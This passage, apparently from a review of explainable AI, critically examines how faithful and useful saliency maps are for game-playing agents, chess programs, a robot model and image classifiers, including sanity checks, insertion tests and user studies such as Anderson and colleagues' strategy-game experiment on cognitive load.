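Huber, Limmer and André looked for the cause by changing one part of the blur method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference. Replacing the formula with one that counts only the chosen action's output made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supported the objection Puri and colleagues had raised with their chess example, that the blur formula also counts changes in the outputs for every other action.

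Some algebra suggests why the formula behaves this way. Suppose a blur changes the activity of the last hidden layer by Δh, and let W be the weights of the output layer. The outputs then change by WΔh, and the blur formula gives

S = ½ ‖WΔh‖²

Now replace W with independent random numbers that have a mean of zero and a variance of σ². With m actions, the average value of S is

½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

The only part of this that varies between regions of the screen is ‖Δh‖, the size of the disturbance in the hidden layer, so on average the regions that disturb it most remain the brightest even when the output layer is random. By contrast, the change in one action's output is the inner product of Δh with a single row of W, so it can be positive, negative or zero, and scrambling that row rearranges the map.

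A method that passes the sanity check may still be unfaithful. Huber, Limmer and André use the check only to identify methods that do not work at all.

### Nearly the same map for every action

Huber, Weitz and colleagues had earlier applied the sanity check to their own version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that divides an agent's output among the pixels. They used 1,000 steps of Pac-Man. The maps changed as the researchers scrambled the network, but they depended too little on its last two layers, which convert detected visual patterns into a Q-value for each action.

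The researchers concluded that the maps are "not class discriminatory", which for an agent means that they do not distinguish one action from another. The maps for "left" and "right" would probably look much the same. Such a map may show what the agent responds to in general, but it poorly explains why the agent went left and not right. Huber, Weitz and colleagues add that methods that do distinguish between actions often have other drawbacks, such as noisy maps.

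Part of the problem may be that a Q-value combines the state value with the advantage. For networks that calculate the two separately, Huber divides the relevance between them in proportion to their size, provided both are positive:

share of the advantage = A / (V + A)

If the state value V is 15 and the advantage A of the chosen action is 0.1, the advantage gets 0.1/15.1 of the total, or less than 1 per cent. The rest goes to the state value and produces the same pattern for every action. Huber coloured the state value's part red and the advantage's part green, because on a map with one colour the part that concerns the choice could be too faint to notice.

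### Restoring the picture piece by piece

Another kind of test checks whether the brightest pixels in a saliency map matter most. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with a fully covered or blurred frame and restores its pixels, brightest first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes this as a test of whether the features an explanation identifies are enough to reproduce the original response. If they are, the output recovers quickly and the area under its curve is large. A deletion test instead removes the brightest pixels first, so a small area is better.

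Huber, Limmer and André used only insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation maps are made. They restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. Some tests covered the frame with black and others with random noise. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action. Before comparing the methods, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that suited each.

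Even after this tuning, no method did well on every version of the test. In Pac-Man, the scores for the advantage, taken from the benchmark and Huber's fuller results, varied a lot with the type of covering. Higher scores are better, and a map of random values provides a baseline.

| Method and how it altered the picture | Insertion test with black | Insertion test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
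| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey patches | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blur method of Greydanus and colleagues | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA has the highest score in both columns, but with different settings. With black circles, SARFA did far better than a random map when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. A perturbation map therefore shows how the agent responds to one way of altering the picture, and its bright areas may not be the ones that matter under another.

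The scores also depended on which output was being explained. When the test used black and measured the Q-value in Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08, SARFA 0.83 and a random map 0.53. SARFA's score fits its narrow focus on the choice of action. Breakout was an exception to the general pattern. LIME scored best there on most versions, although the results varied more from frame to frame than in any other game.

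These scores have the same weakness that Atrey and colleagues found in blurring. A black screen with a few restored patches would never appear in the game. Huber reports that agents sometimes assigned a higher value to the fully covered frame than to the original, which suggests that their outputs on such frames are not very meaningful. A low insertion score might therefore result from a poor map or from a flaw in the test.

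### Can a better formula or a better claim repair this?

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that these results discredit certain formulas and careless claims, and that researchers can improve on both. SARFA is the main example of a better formula. Puri and colleagues tested it automatically on 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move in each puzzle, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. The researchers then compared those pieces with the saliency scores SARFA gave each piece when applied to the chess program Stockfish.

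They measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92 and beat both the blur formula and object saliency. Its result stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a piece that the experts considered unimportant, and again when they removed one that SARFA had scored as unimportant.

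Huber objects that this measures agreement with people, not faithfulness to the program. The experts marked what makes the move good, so if a program chose that move for a strange reason, a faithful map would differ from their markings and score badly. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, so its reasons probably overlap with those of a strong player. We have less reason to assume this about an Atari agent, which may be following the opponent's paddle when a person would follow the ball.

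Chess also avoids one difficulty with video games, because removing a piece usually leaves a legal position and so changes the state of the game, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. Puri and colleagues skipped removals that would leave an illegal position, such as taking away the king. For Atari games, they went back to blurring, and their evidence there consists of example pictures that look more focused.

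Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA alters each feature separately and can go wrong when features depend on one another. If an agent can find the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, hiding one may have little effect because the other is still visible, so the map could understate the importance of both. A better formula can make a map respond to the chosen action, which the blur method does poorly, but it does not solve the problem of dependent features.

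Better claims have held up well in the one recent case where researchers tested them thoroughly. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout. The new colours were unfamiliar to all 40 agents, but performance collapsed only in those that paid a lot of attention to the bricks, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result.

Beylier and colleagues found the same heavy attention to the bricks with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, so it was not a quirk of relevance propagation. This result is stronger than any single map could provide, but it supports only a modest claim about how much certain agents depend on the look of the bricks. It leaves open whether the agents use the bricks to aim, to judge how the game is going or for something else.

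### Rerunning the whole task

Sanity checks and insertion tests use one frame at a time. But an agent's action affects what it sees next, so an input that barely changes one action can still determine whether the whole task succeeds. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured this for OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm, on 30 simulated tasks. The model receives images from two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction.

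Kim and Park divided each task into between three and six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate block. They replaced some of the blocks with uninformative substitutes, such as an average camera image, and reran the task from the beginning. A block's importance φ is the amount it adds to the chance of success, averaged over 128 random orders in which the blocks could be restored:

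φ(b) = average of [V(blocks before b, plus b) − V(blocks before b)]

where V is the success rate with only those blocks intact. This average, known as a Shapley value, takes account of the fact that a block may matter only when another is missing. In pairs of blocks that seemed to duplicate each other, the later block's contribution rose from 0.025 to 0.082 once the earlier one was gone. A method that hides one thing at a time can miss this.

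Kim and Park then compared their ranking with one based on how far each replacement changed the robot's immediate action, which is the idea behind perturbation saliency. They removed the highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success the robot lost. The score was 0.810 for their ranking, 0.670 for the immediate-action ranking and 0.278 for a random order. The immediate-action ranking captured much, but not all, of what the robot needed. When they kept only the highest-ranked blocks, the scores were 0.104, 0.030 and 0.005 respectively, because a few inputs were seldom enough to complete a task.

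The type of replacement mattered less here than in the Atari benchmark. Kim and Park tried average images, grey, blur and noise, and the resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.82. This may be because a whole camera feed is a much larger unit than a patch of pixels.

The study's ranking had an advantage in the comparison because it was built from the same kind of rerun used to test it. Replacing one block at a time and rerunning the task scored 0.780 on the removal test, which is not clearly worse than the study's ranking. The study also covers only one robot model, in simulation. It ranks entire inputs, so it can show that the wrist camera matters while the arm is reaching for an object, but not which part of the camera's image the robot uses.

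## Small tests of whether maps help people judge or predict an agent

Only experiments with people can show whether a saliency map helps them, though experiments on the network can show whether the map is faithful. The first experiments with people that used maps of game-playing programs, from 2018 and 2019, were small. Participants chose the sounder of two agents, matched maps to clips, predicted a move or solved chess puzzles. The maps helped much more with some of these tasks than with others.

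### Choosing the sounder of two Breakout agents

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University about two agents from their hint-pixel test, an overfit agent that could rely on the hint pixels and a control agent that could not. The students watched a plain video of each agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

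| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | After the plain videos | After the videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
| The overfit agent | 15 students (48.4%) | 8 students (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 students (16.1%) | 5 students (16.1%) |

The agents looked almost the same in the plain videos, so the students' first answers were close to what guessing would produce. After seeing the maps, seven more students chose the control agent. Students generally wrote that they had switched because the overfit agent attended mostly to "the green dots".

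Students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without the maps, 21 said that the overfit agent used the ball, while with the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. Only 18 students chose the control agent as the more robust one, so at least three noticed the hint pixels but didn't draw that conclusion. The maps did less to clarify what the control agent used. The number of students who said it mainly used the ball fell from 13 to 10, probably because the maps highlighted the ball, the paddle and the bricks together.

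Everyone saw the plain videos first, and the survey had no control group. Even without maps, some students might have changed their answers after watching the plain videos a second time, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. A separate group without maps would have made it possible to measure this. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes the design of a later 124-person experiment with a strategy game, which did include such a group.

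Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and their totals don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, an exact McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same people, gives a p-value of about 0.016. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the p-value is about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

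Since the students remarked on the dots, the maps probably caused much of the change. But the test was also easy for viewers, because highlighting pixels that had no role in the game was enough to make the agent look suspicious.

### Reading a map and using it

Iyer and colleagues, also in 2018, tested object saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. Unlike most pixel-level agents, this one received both the screen image and layers that marked where each type of object was.

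In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice and then saw three frames of an object saliency map, from before, during and after the agent's last decision. They had to say whether the map came from that clip, which it did in half of the 20 trials. In the rest, it came from a clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not tell from her position alone.

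Participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Although individuals were often mistaken, their pooled answers distinguished the right maps from the wrong ones fairly well. Iyer and colleagues scored each trial by the share of participants who answered "match", and the area under the ROC curve was 0.81. Accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second, which Iyer and colleagues interpret as learning. But every participant saw the trials in the same order, so the later ones may just have been easier.

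Participants who answered "match" also had to explain why Ms. Pac-Man had moved as she did, for example to eat more pellets while avoiding a ghost. Iyer and colleagues planned to measure how well these explanations agreed with the maps but report no score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maps led to better explanations.

In the prediction task, two equal groups of participants watched clips that stopped just before the agent chose a direction. One group then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other saw the corresponding map frames. Over ten clips, the map group predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse with maps to about 9 points better, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

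The map group did as well as the screenshot group even though the map frames did not show the walls of the maze or make clear what each object was. Iyer and colleagues conclude that both kinds of picture are useful, but they did not test the two together. Object saliency is specific to the chosen action, so the map for the last frame depended on the move that participants were trying to predict. This gave the map group an advantage, since the map could have revealed part of the answer, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

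In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75 per cent predicted that she would go left, and nearly all of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60 per cent correctly predicted that she would keep going down, because of the dark marks below her. The map seems to have helped by drawing attention away from the cherry, which a human player would want.

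The map group also did better on one other clip and worse on a third. The p-values for the three clips were 0.007, 0.025 and 0.027, all above the 0.005 threshold that a standard correction for ten comparisons requires. A separate test did show that the effect of the maps varied between clips, so the cherry result may be real, but it needs to be replicated with clips chosen in advance.

Iyer and colleagues suspect that short training and testing people in groups lowered the scores. Even so, matching a map to a clip only requires a person to recognise the scene and work out which objects mattered in it, whereas predicting a move also requires knowing what the agent will do about those objects. The shading shows that a ghost lowers the value of a move and that some pellets raise it, but the viewer still has to guess how that move compares with the others.

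### Maps as hints for chess players

A chess study found the largest benefit. In 2019, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800 to 40 strong club players, whose Elo ratings were between 1600 and 2000. For each puzzle, a player tried to find the correct move using either a plain board or a board with one of three saliency maps of the chess program Stockfish.

| What the player saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
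|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Map by Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object saliency map by Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

With SARFA maps, which concentrate on the chosen move, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than with no map, and did so faster. Players did worse with the other two kinds of map than with none. Puri and colleagues observed that maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also report that players with object saliency maps, which highlighted few pieces, solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took about 25 seconds longer, which contradicts their description of these maps as "marginally better" than no map.

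Puri and colleagues do not report a significance test or explain how they assigned maps to players and puzzles. If each condition received an equal share of the 600 answers, about 150, SARFA's gain is almost three times its standard error. That would be fairly strong evidence if all the answers were independent, but each player gave several.

Chess puzzles are a favourable case for saliency maps. These players already knew the rules and common tactics, so if a map highlighted a rook and a bishop, they could work out how the two might combine. The board also stayed still, and they spent more than a minute on it. Someone watching a saliency video of Breakout has to interpret a map that changes from frame to frame, and may not know what tactics the agent has learned.

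The players also didn't have to understand Stockfish. The maps explained the move Stockfish had chosen, and Stockfish is strong enough that its move in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a good map worked as a hint about which pieces to consider. A teacher who circled the same pieces might have helped just as much. The experiment shows that the SARFA maps gave players useful information about chess, but not that players could use them to predict Stockfish's moves or notice its mistakes.

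*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that this kind of help disappears once people have seen the model's answer. In its experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles that required several steps of logic. They first answered alone, then saw the answer chosen by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. Their accuracy improved after they saw the model's answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the heatmap or written explanation. The chess players, by contrast, had not seen Stockfish's move, so a map could still narrow their search.

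### Predicting an image classifier

Researchers have done many more user experiments with image classifiers than with agents, often with separate groups of participants. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the classifier's results for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

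The group with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for the group without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The classifier had reported the animal in 10 of the 14, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71 per cent, although participants had no way of knowing this. The maps did not change participants' confidence.

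The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the classifier. Participants were asked which features it was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9 per cent of those named by people with maps and 54.6 per cent of those named by people without them. The rest were general properties, such as colour and image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a person who notices a feature still has to judge how much it will matter in a new photograph, where it may look different or appear alongside other features. Participants in all groups did worst on the classifier's errors, correctly predicting only 46.9 per cent of its false detections and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

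The gain may have been small because the maps were unfaithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by simulating a classifier with a known rule. The study used line graphs instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on what they knew about cats or horses. The 200 participants saw graphs with highlighted regions that overlapped the truly relevant region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on their group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the classifier's answer in 20 more.

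Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, so faithfulness mattered. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. But even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. A good prediction score therefore doesn't prove that a person has a correct mental model of how the system decides.

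People's ratings of the maps are an even weaker guide. In the same experiment, ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, which users usually can't check. Papers that propose new saliency methods still rely on such ratings. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants viewed maps of agents playing Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest and answered yes or no to whether the explanation matched their understanding and was reasonable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps of image classifiers gave them enough information and made them trust the result. These questions favour maps that look the way viewers expect, so the maps of the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle would probably have scored well.

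### When knowing where to look is enough

Maps can improve prediction considerably when the system relies on a cue that viewers can easily name. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for three experiments, with about 30 in each group after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps.

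In the first experiment, a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of its answers, while people who had studied the examples alone predicted 62.9 per cent. Another group, which saw placebo maps that marked visually striking areas regardless of what the classifier used, scored 61.4 per cent. The Grad-CAM maps therefore did not help merely because a colourful overlay made people pay more attention.

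The second experiment used two kinds of leaf that participants could not easily tell apart by shape, and the gain was smaller. In the last round, people without maps scored 78.6 per cent, while the groups with maps scored between 79.5 and 86.3 per cent. In the third experiment, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six kinds of map improved scores significantly.

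Colin and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a map shows where the classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A viewer who sees snow highlighted can name the cue and look for it in the next picture, but one who sees a fox's ears highlighted still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness matters. The maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. Faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, did not predict which maps would be useful.

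Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found a similar pattern across 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55 per cent reported some benefit, 70 per cent reported some result with no effect and 30 per cent reported some harm (one study could report several outcomes). Maps helped most consistently with detecting faults and biases, although participants in some studies did not fully reject a biased system after seeing its maps. No study in which people predicted a system's output found a consistent benefit. Müller counts the SARFA result as a case in which knowing where to look was exactly what the task required.

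The Breakout survey fits the same pattern, because the students only had to notice that an agent was responding to something irrelevant. Predicting an agent's next move is usually harder. A snowy background pointed to one answer, "wolf", but a nearby ghost can lead Ms. Pac-Man to move in any direction, depending on the walls, the pellets and what the agent has learned. Iyer and colleagues' participants had to make this kind of prediction, and the maps gave them no clear advantage over ordinary screenshots.

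## The strategy-game experiment and the evidence on mental effort

Iyer and colleagues showed people a saliency map of the same decision they had to predict. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) instead tested what people learn from explanations over a whole session. In the experiment, 124 people without AI training predicted an agent's decisions one after another and then described how the agent worked. A longer article, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added participants' ratings of their mental effort. The experiment suggests that explanations can overload people, but it provides little evidence that saliency maps alone are responsible.

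### Fourteen decisions by a tank

Anderson and colleagues recruited the participants at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About half studied engineering, and 78 per cent had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, in which players command units and buildings without taking turns. Commercial games of this kind allow so many actions that viewers can miss the important ones, so the researchers built a much simpler game.

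In the game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point, it has to attack one of the objects around it. These can be forts, tanks, towns or cities, and either enemies or friends. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the task ends when it dies. Participants followed the agent through four such tasks, with 14 decisions in all.

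After a 20-minute tutorial, participants looked at the game map for the first decision, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They saw what the agent did, along with any explanation, only after they had answered. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. Because of this order, an explanation could help with a prediction only through what it had taught the participant about earlier decisions.

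The experiment had four groups of about 30 people. The control group saw the game and the agent's actions but no explanation. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Anderson and colleagues assigned whole sessions of one to six people to a group, but analysed the participants as if they had assigned each person separately. This could make the results look slightly more certain than they are, although the participants worked alone.

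### What the bars and maps showed

The reward bars came from reward decomposition, which splits the agent's predicted reward into named parts. The agent learned a separate Q-value for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Its overall Q-value for an action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c is the type of reward. As a made-up example, suppose that attacking a large fort has bars of +90 for destroying an enemy fort, +30 for damaging one and −50 for damage to friendly forts, for a total of 70. Attacking a small fort has bars of +60, +15 and −10, for a total of 65. The agent attacks the large fort, and the viewer can see that it is accepting a larger expected loss for a larger expected gain. With four possible actions, there were 24 bars on the screen.

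The agent's input was a stack of seven 40-by-40 grids rather than a game screen, so its saliency maps differed from the overlays in most Atari studies. Each grid recorded one kind of information, such as where the large forts were or how much health each object had. Anderson and colleagues therefore made five maps, one for each attribute: health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and whether the object was a tank.

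To make a map, they changed one attribute of one object and recorded how much the predicted reward changed:

Δ = |Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

where s is the original situation and s′ is the altered one. They turned large forts into small ones, for example, and friends into enemies. For health, they tried values 30 per cent higher and 30 per cent lower and kept the larger effect. The objects with the greatest effect appeared yellow or white, and those with little effect appeared dark red or black.

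This is a form of object saliency, and it provides some of the information that Colin and colleagues found missing from ordinary maps. If a fort is bright on the health map and dark on the size map, it matters because of its health rather than its size. However, the viewer has to study several maps instead of one. Like the blur formula, this formula ignores the direction of the change.

In the tutorial, the researchers described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This is easy to remember, but it doesn't explain that brightness shows how much a prediction would change if the object were different. If a fort is bright on the friend-or-enemy map, for example, the prediction would change a lot if the fort switched sides. A participant who takes brightness to mean gaze might expect the agent to attack whatever it "looks at", but an object can also be bright because it affects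 the expected reward for attacking something else.

### Describing how the agent works

At the end of the session, participants described the agent's method in their own words. Anderson and colleagues used these answers to score each person's mental model of how the agent decides. A full score of 100 required four ideas, worth 25 each: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Scores rose slightly for subtler insights and fell slightly for mistakes.

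The group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The gap, estimated from the published sums of squares, was about 23 points, which is large, although scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 31. The groups with only maps or only bars did not score significantly higher than the control group.

Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups to separate the effects of the two kinds of explanation. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher on average than those who did not (p = 0.012). Participants who saw maps, with or without bars, also scored somewhat higher on average, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). Since both comparisons include the group that saw maps and bars together, the second would not show that maps help by themselves even if it were significant.

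The scoring may also have favoured participants who saw the bars. A quarter of the marks were for writing that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen bars. They were correct, but some of them may only have been repeating what they had been shown.

The agent's Q-values also included large expected losses from hurting friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. This finding is harder to dismiss in the same way. The trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice. Anderson and colleagues call the exaggerated prediction "paranoia" and trace it to the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training. That behaviour included some randomly chosen actions, such as attacks on friends. The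 agent stopped acting randomly after training but kept the pessimistic predictions.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this flaw. One wrote that the agent seemed "afraid of what might happen" on a future map full of friendly forts. The bars showed the expected loss directly, while the maps showed only how sensitive the prediction was.

The maps seemed to help people notice a different feature of the agent, which was that it changed its behaviour when its tank was close to death and sometimes made what Anderson and colleagues call "suicide" attacks. Fifteen participants described a change of this kind, and ten of them had seen maps. This is weak evidence. About half of all participants saw maps, so even if the maps had no effect, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that at least ten of the fifteen had seen them.

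### Predicting the next attack

No group was reliably best at predicting the agent. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. No group did better than 25 per cent on these, which is about the rate expected from guessing among four objects.

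The bars appeared to help when an enemy tank was on the map. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. Many participants expected the agent to defend the city. At one of these decision points, only 19 people predicted correctly, and 68 per cent of them had seen bars. None of the six reward types was for damaging an enemy tank, so the bars may have made it easier to see that other targets were worth more.

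At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both maps and bars had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. At one of these points, a participant with both explanations considered the tank's health, then friends and enemies, then which enemies had more health, and chose the wrong target. A control participant simply picked the enemy with the lowest health, which was the right answer.

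These comments make overload plausible, but the scores alone are not strong evidence for it. If the four groups were equally good and their ranking at each decision were random, this exact pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten. The group with both explanations also had the highest accuracy at the two decisions about similar enemies, although it did no better than guessing there.

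Participants' reasons for their predictions show that they used the two kinds of explanation differently. Anderson and colleagues counted how often each person cited the current state of the game, and how often each person predicted the next explanation and inferred the action from it. In the second case, someone might expect an attack on a large fort because it would have the tallest bars. The table gives the average counts per person over the 14 decisions.

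| Group | Cited the current game | Predicted the next explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.6 | – |
| Maps only | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Bars only | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Maps and bars | 10.4 | 3.3 |

People who had only maps reasoned much like people who had no explanation. In the group with both maps and bars, 91 per cent of the predicted explanations concerned only the bars. Participants may have used the maps without mentioning them, since someone who cited a fort's size and health could have learned from the maps that these attributes matter. But imagining the next map would not have helped much with a prediction, because it would not have shown which target had the highest expected reward.

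Thinking about the bars did not reliably help either. The group with only bars cited the current game significantly less often than the other groups, and everyone in it was wrong on one of the decisions about similar enemies. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to realise how much the tank's own health mattered.

### Measuring mental effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task or display demands. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself, which here was working out what the agent would do. Germane load comes from learning what an explanation means and applying it. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help with the problem, such as searching many maps for the one that matters. Designers try to reduce extraneous load because it leaves people with less attention for the problem.

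Researchers have several ways to measure cognitive load, and each has weaknesses:

- **Time.** People usually take longer when a task demands more effort, but they may also take longer because they are interested. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend recording answer times as a proxy for load but call them "very noisy".
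- **Errors.** People make more mistakes when they are overloaded, but also when an explanation is easy to follow and misleading.
- **Rating scales.** The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success. Other scales ask for a single rating of effort. All of them depend on people judging their own effort accurately.
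- **Second tasks.** A participant might have to press a key whenever a tone sounds while studying an explanation. Slower responses suggest that the explanation leaves less attention to spare. This avoids relying on people's opinions, but the tone can itself disrupt the main task.

Eye tracking is another possible measure of mental effort, but Anderson and colleagues considered it too costly with 124 participants. They did not use a second task either. In their 2019 paper, they inferred overload from errors, time and comments, and in the 2020 article they added NASA-TLX ratings.

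### Where the overload came from

The group with both explanations was slower than its two parts would suggest. Anderson and colleagues estimated how long this group should have taken if the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars simply added up:

expected time with both = time with maps + time with bars − time with neither

Suppose, for example, that the control group took two minutes over a decision, the map group three and the bar group three and a half. If the delays simply add up, the group with both should take four and a half. At every decision point, the group with both took longer than an estimate made this way. It also ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. Given the sizes of the groups, that is roughly 4 per cent of its decisions and less than 1 per cent of everyone else's. One participant in the group complained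 that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor using both maps and bars.

But the group with both maps and bars could also see more maps. The group with only maps had one row, for the overall value of the chosen action, while the group with both had up to four, because each kind of predicted reward had its own maps. If each row contained all five attributes, that made up to 20 maps instead of 5. The extra time may therefore reflect the number of maps rather than the difficulty of combining maps with bars. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they would have needed eye tracking to find out how many rows people used.

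The time limit was also the same for every group. After each decision, participants who saw both explanations had to say which map and which bar were most important and give reasons, while the other groups answered only one of these questions or neither. The estimate allows for the time these answers took, but the count of timeouts does not, so some of the timeouts may have happened because these participants had more to write.

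The effort ratings suggest that the bars were more demanding than the maps. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues left the control group out of this test because they wanted to measure the demand of the explanations rather than of the game. They therefore report no test of whether maps alone were more demanding than no explanation.

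More mental demand isn't necessarily bad. The people who saw bars also described the agent better and were the only ones to notice its exaggerated predictions of loss, so some of their effort may have gone into learning. The NASA-TLX doesn't distinguish this effort from the effort of searching a crowded screen. Participants filled it in only once, after about two hours of predicting, reading and writing, so their ratings cover the whole session and not just the explanations.

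Anderson and colleagues also conclude that combining maps and bars was disproportionately demanding. They base this on ratings of time pressure, which they analyzed the same way as time. They estimated how much pressure the group with both would report if the effects of maps and bars simply added up, and the group reported more (p = 0.015).

This result is weaker than it looks. The p-value is one-sided, and the test seems to treat the estimate as exact, although it comes from the averages of three other groups, which are themselves uncertain. If ratings varied by similar amounts in all four groups, accounting for this uncertainty would double the standard error and reduce the t statistic from 2.29 to about 1.15, well short of significance. The participants' comments and the timeouts still suggest that the combined display was too much for some people, but the ratings do not establish that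 combining maps with bars created a burden beyond what each added separately.

The experiment therefore supports a warning against showing people everything at once, but it is only weak evidence against saliency maps. It also does not settle the broader claim that exchanging raw data overloads people, because the bars summarised the agent's predictions in named categories and still took more mental effort than the maps.

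The results also may not apply to a saliency map overlaid on a game screen. Like the chess players, Anderson and colleagues' participants had a still picture and plenty of time. A saliency video shows only one map at a time, but the map keeps changing and covers part of the game, so it could be easier or harder to use.

### Later measurements

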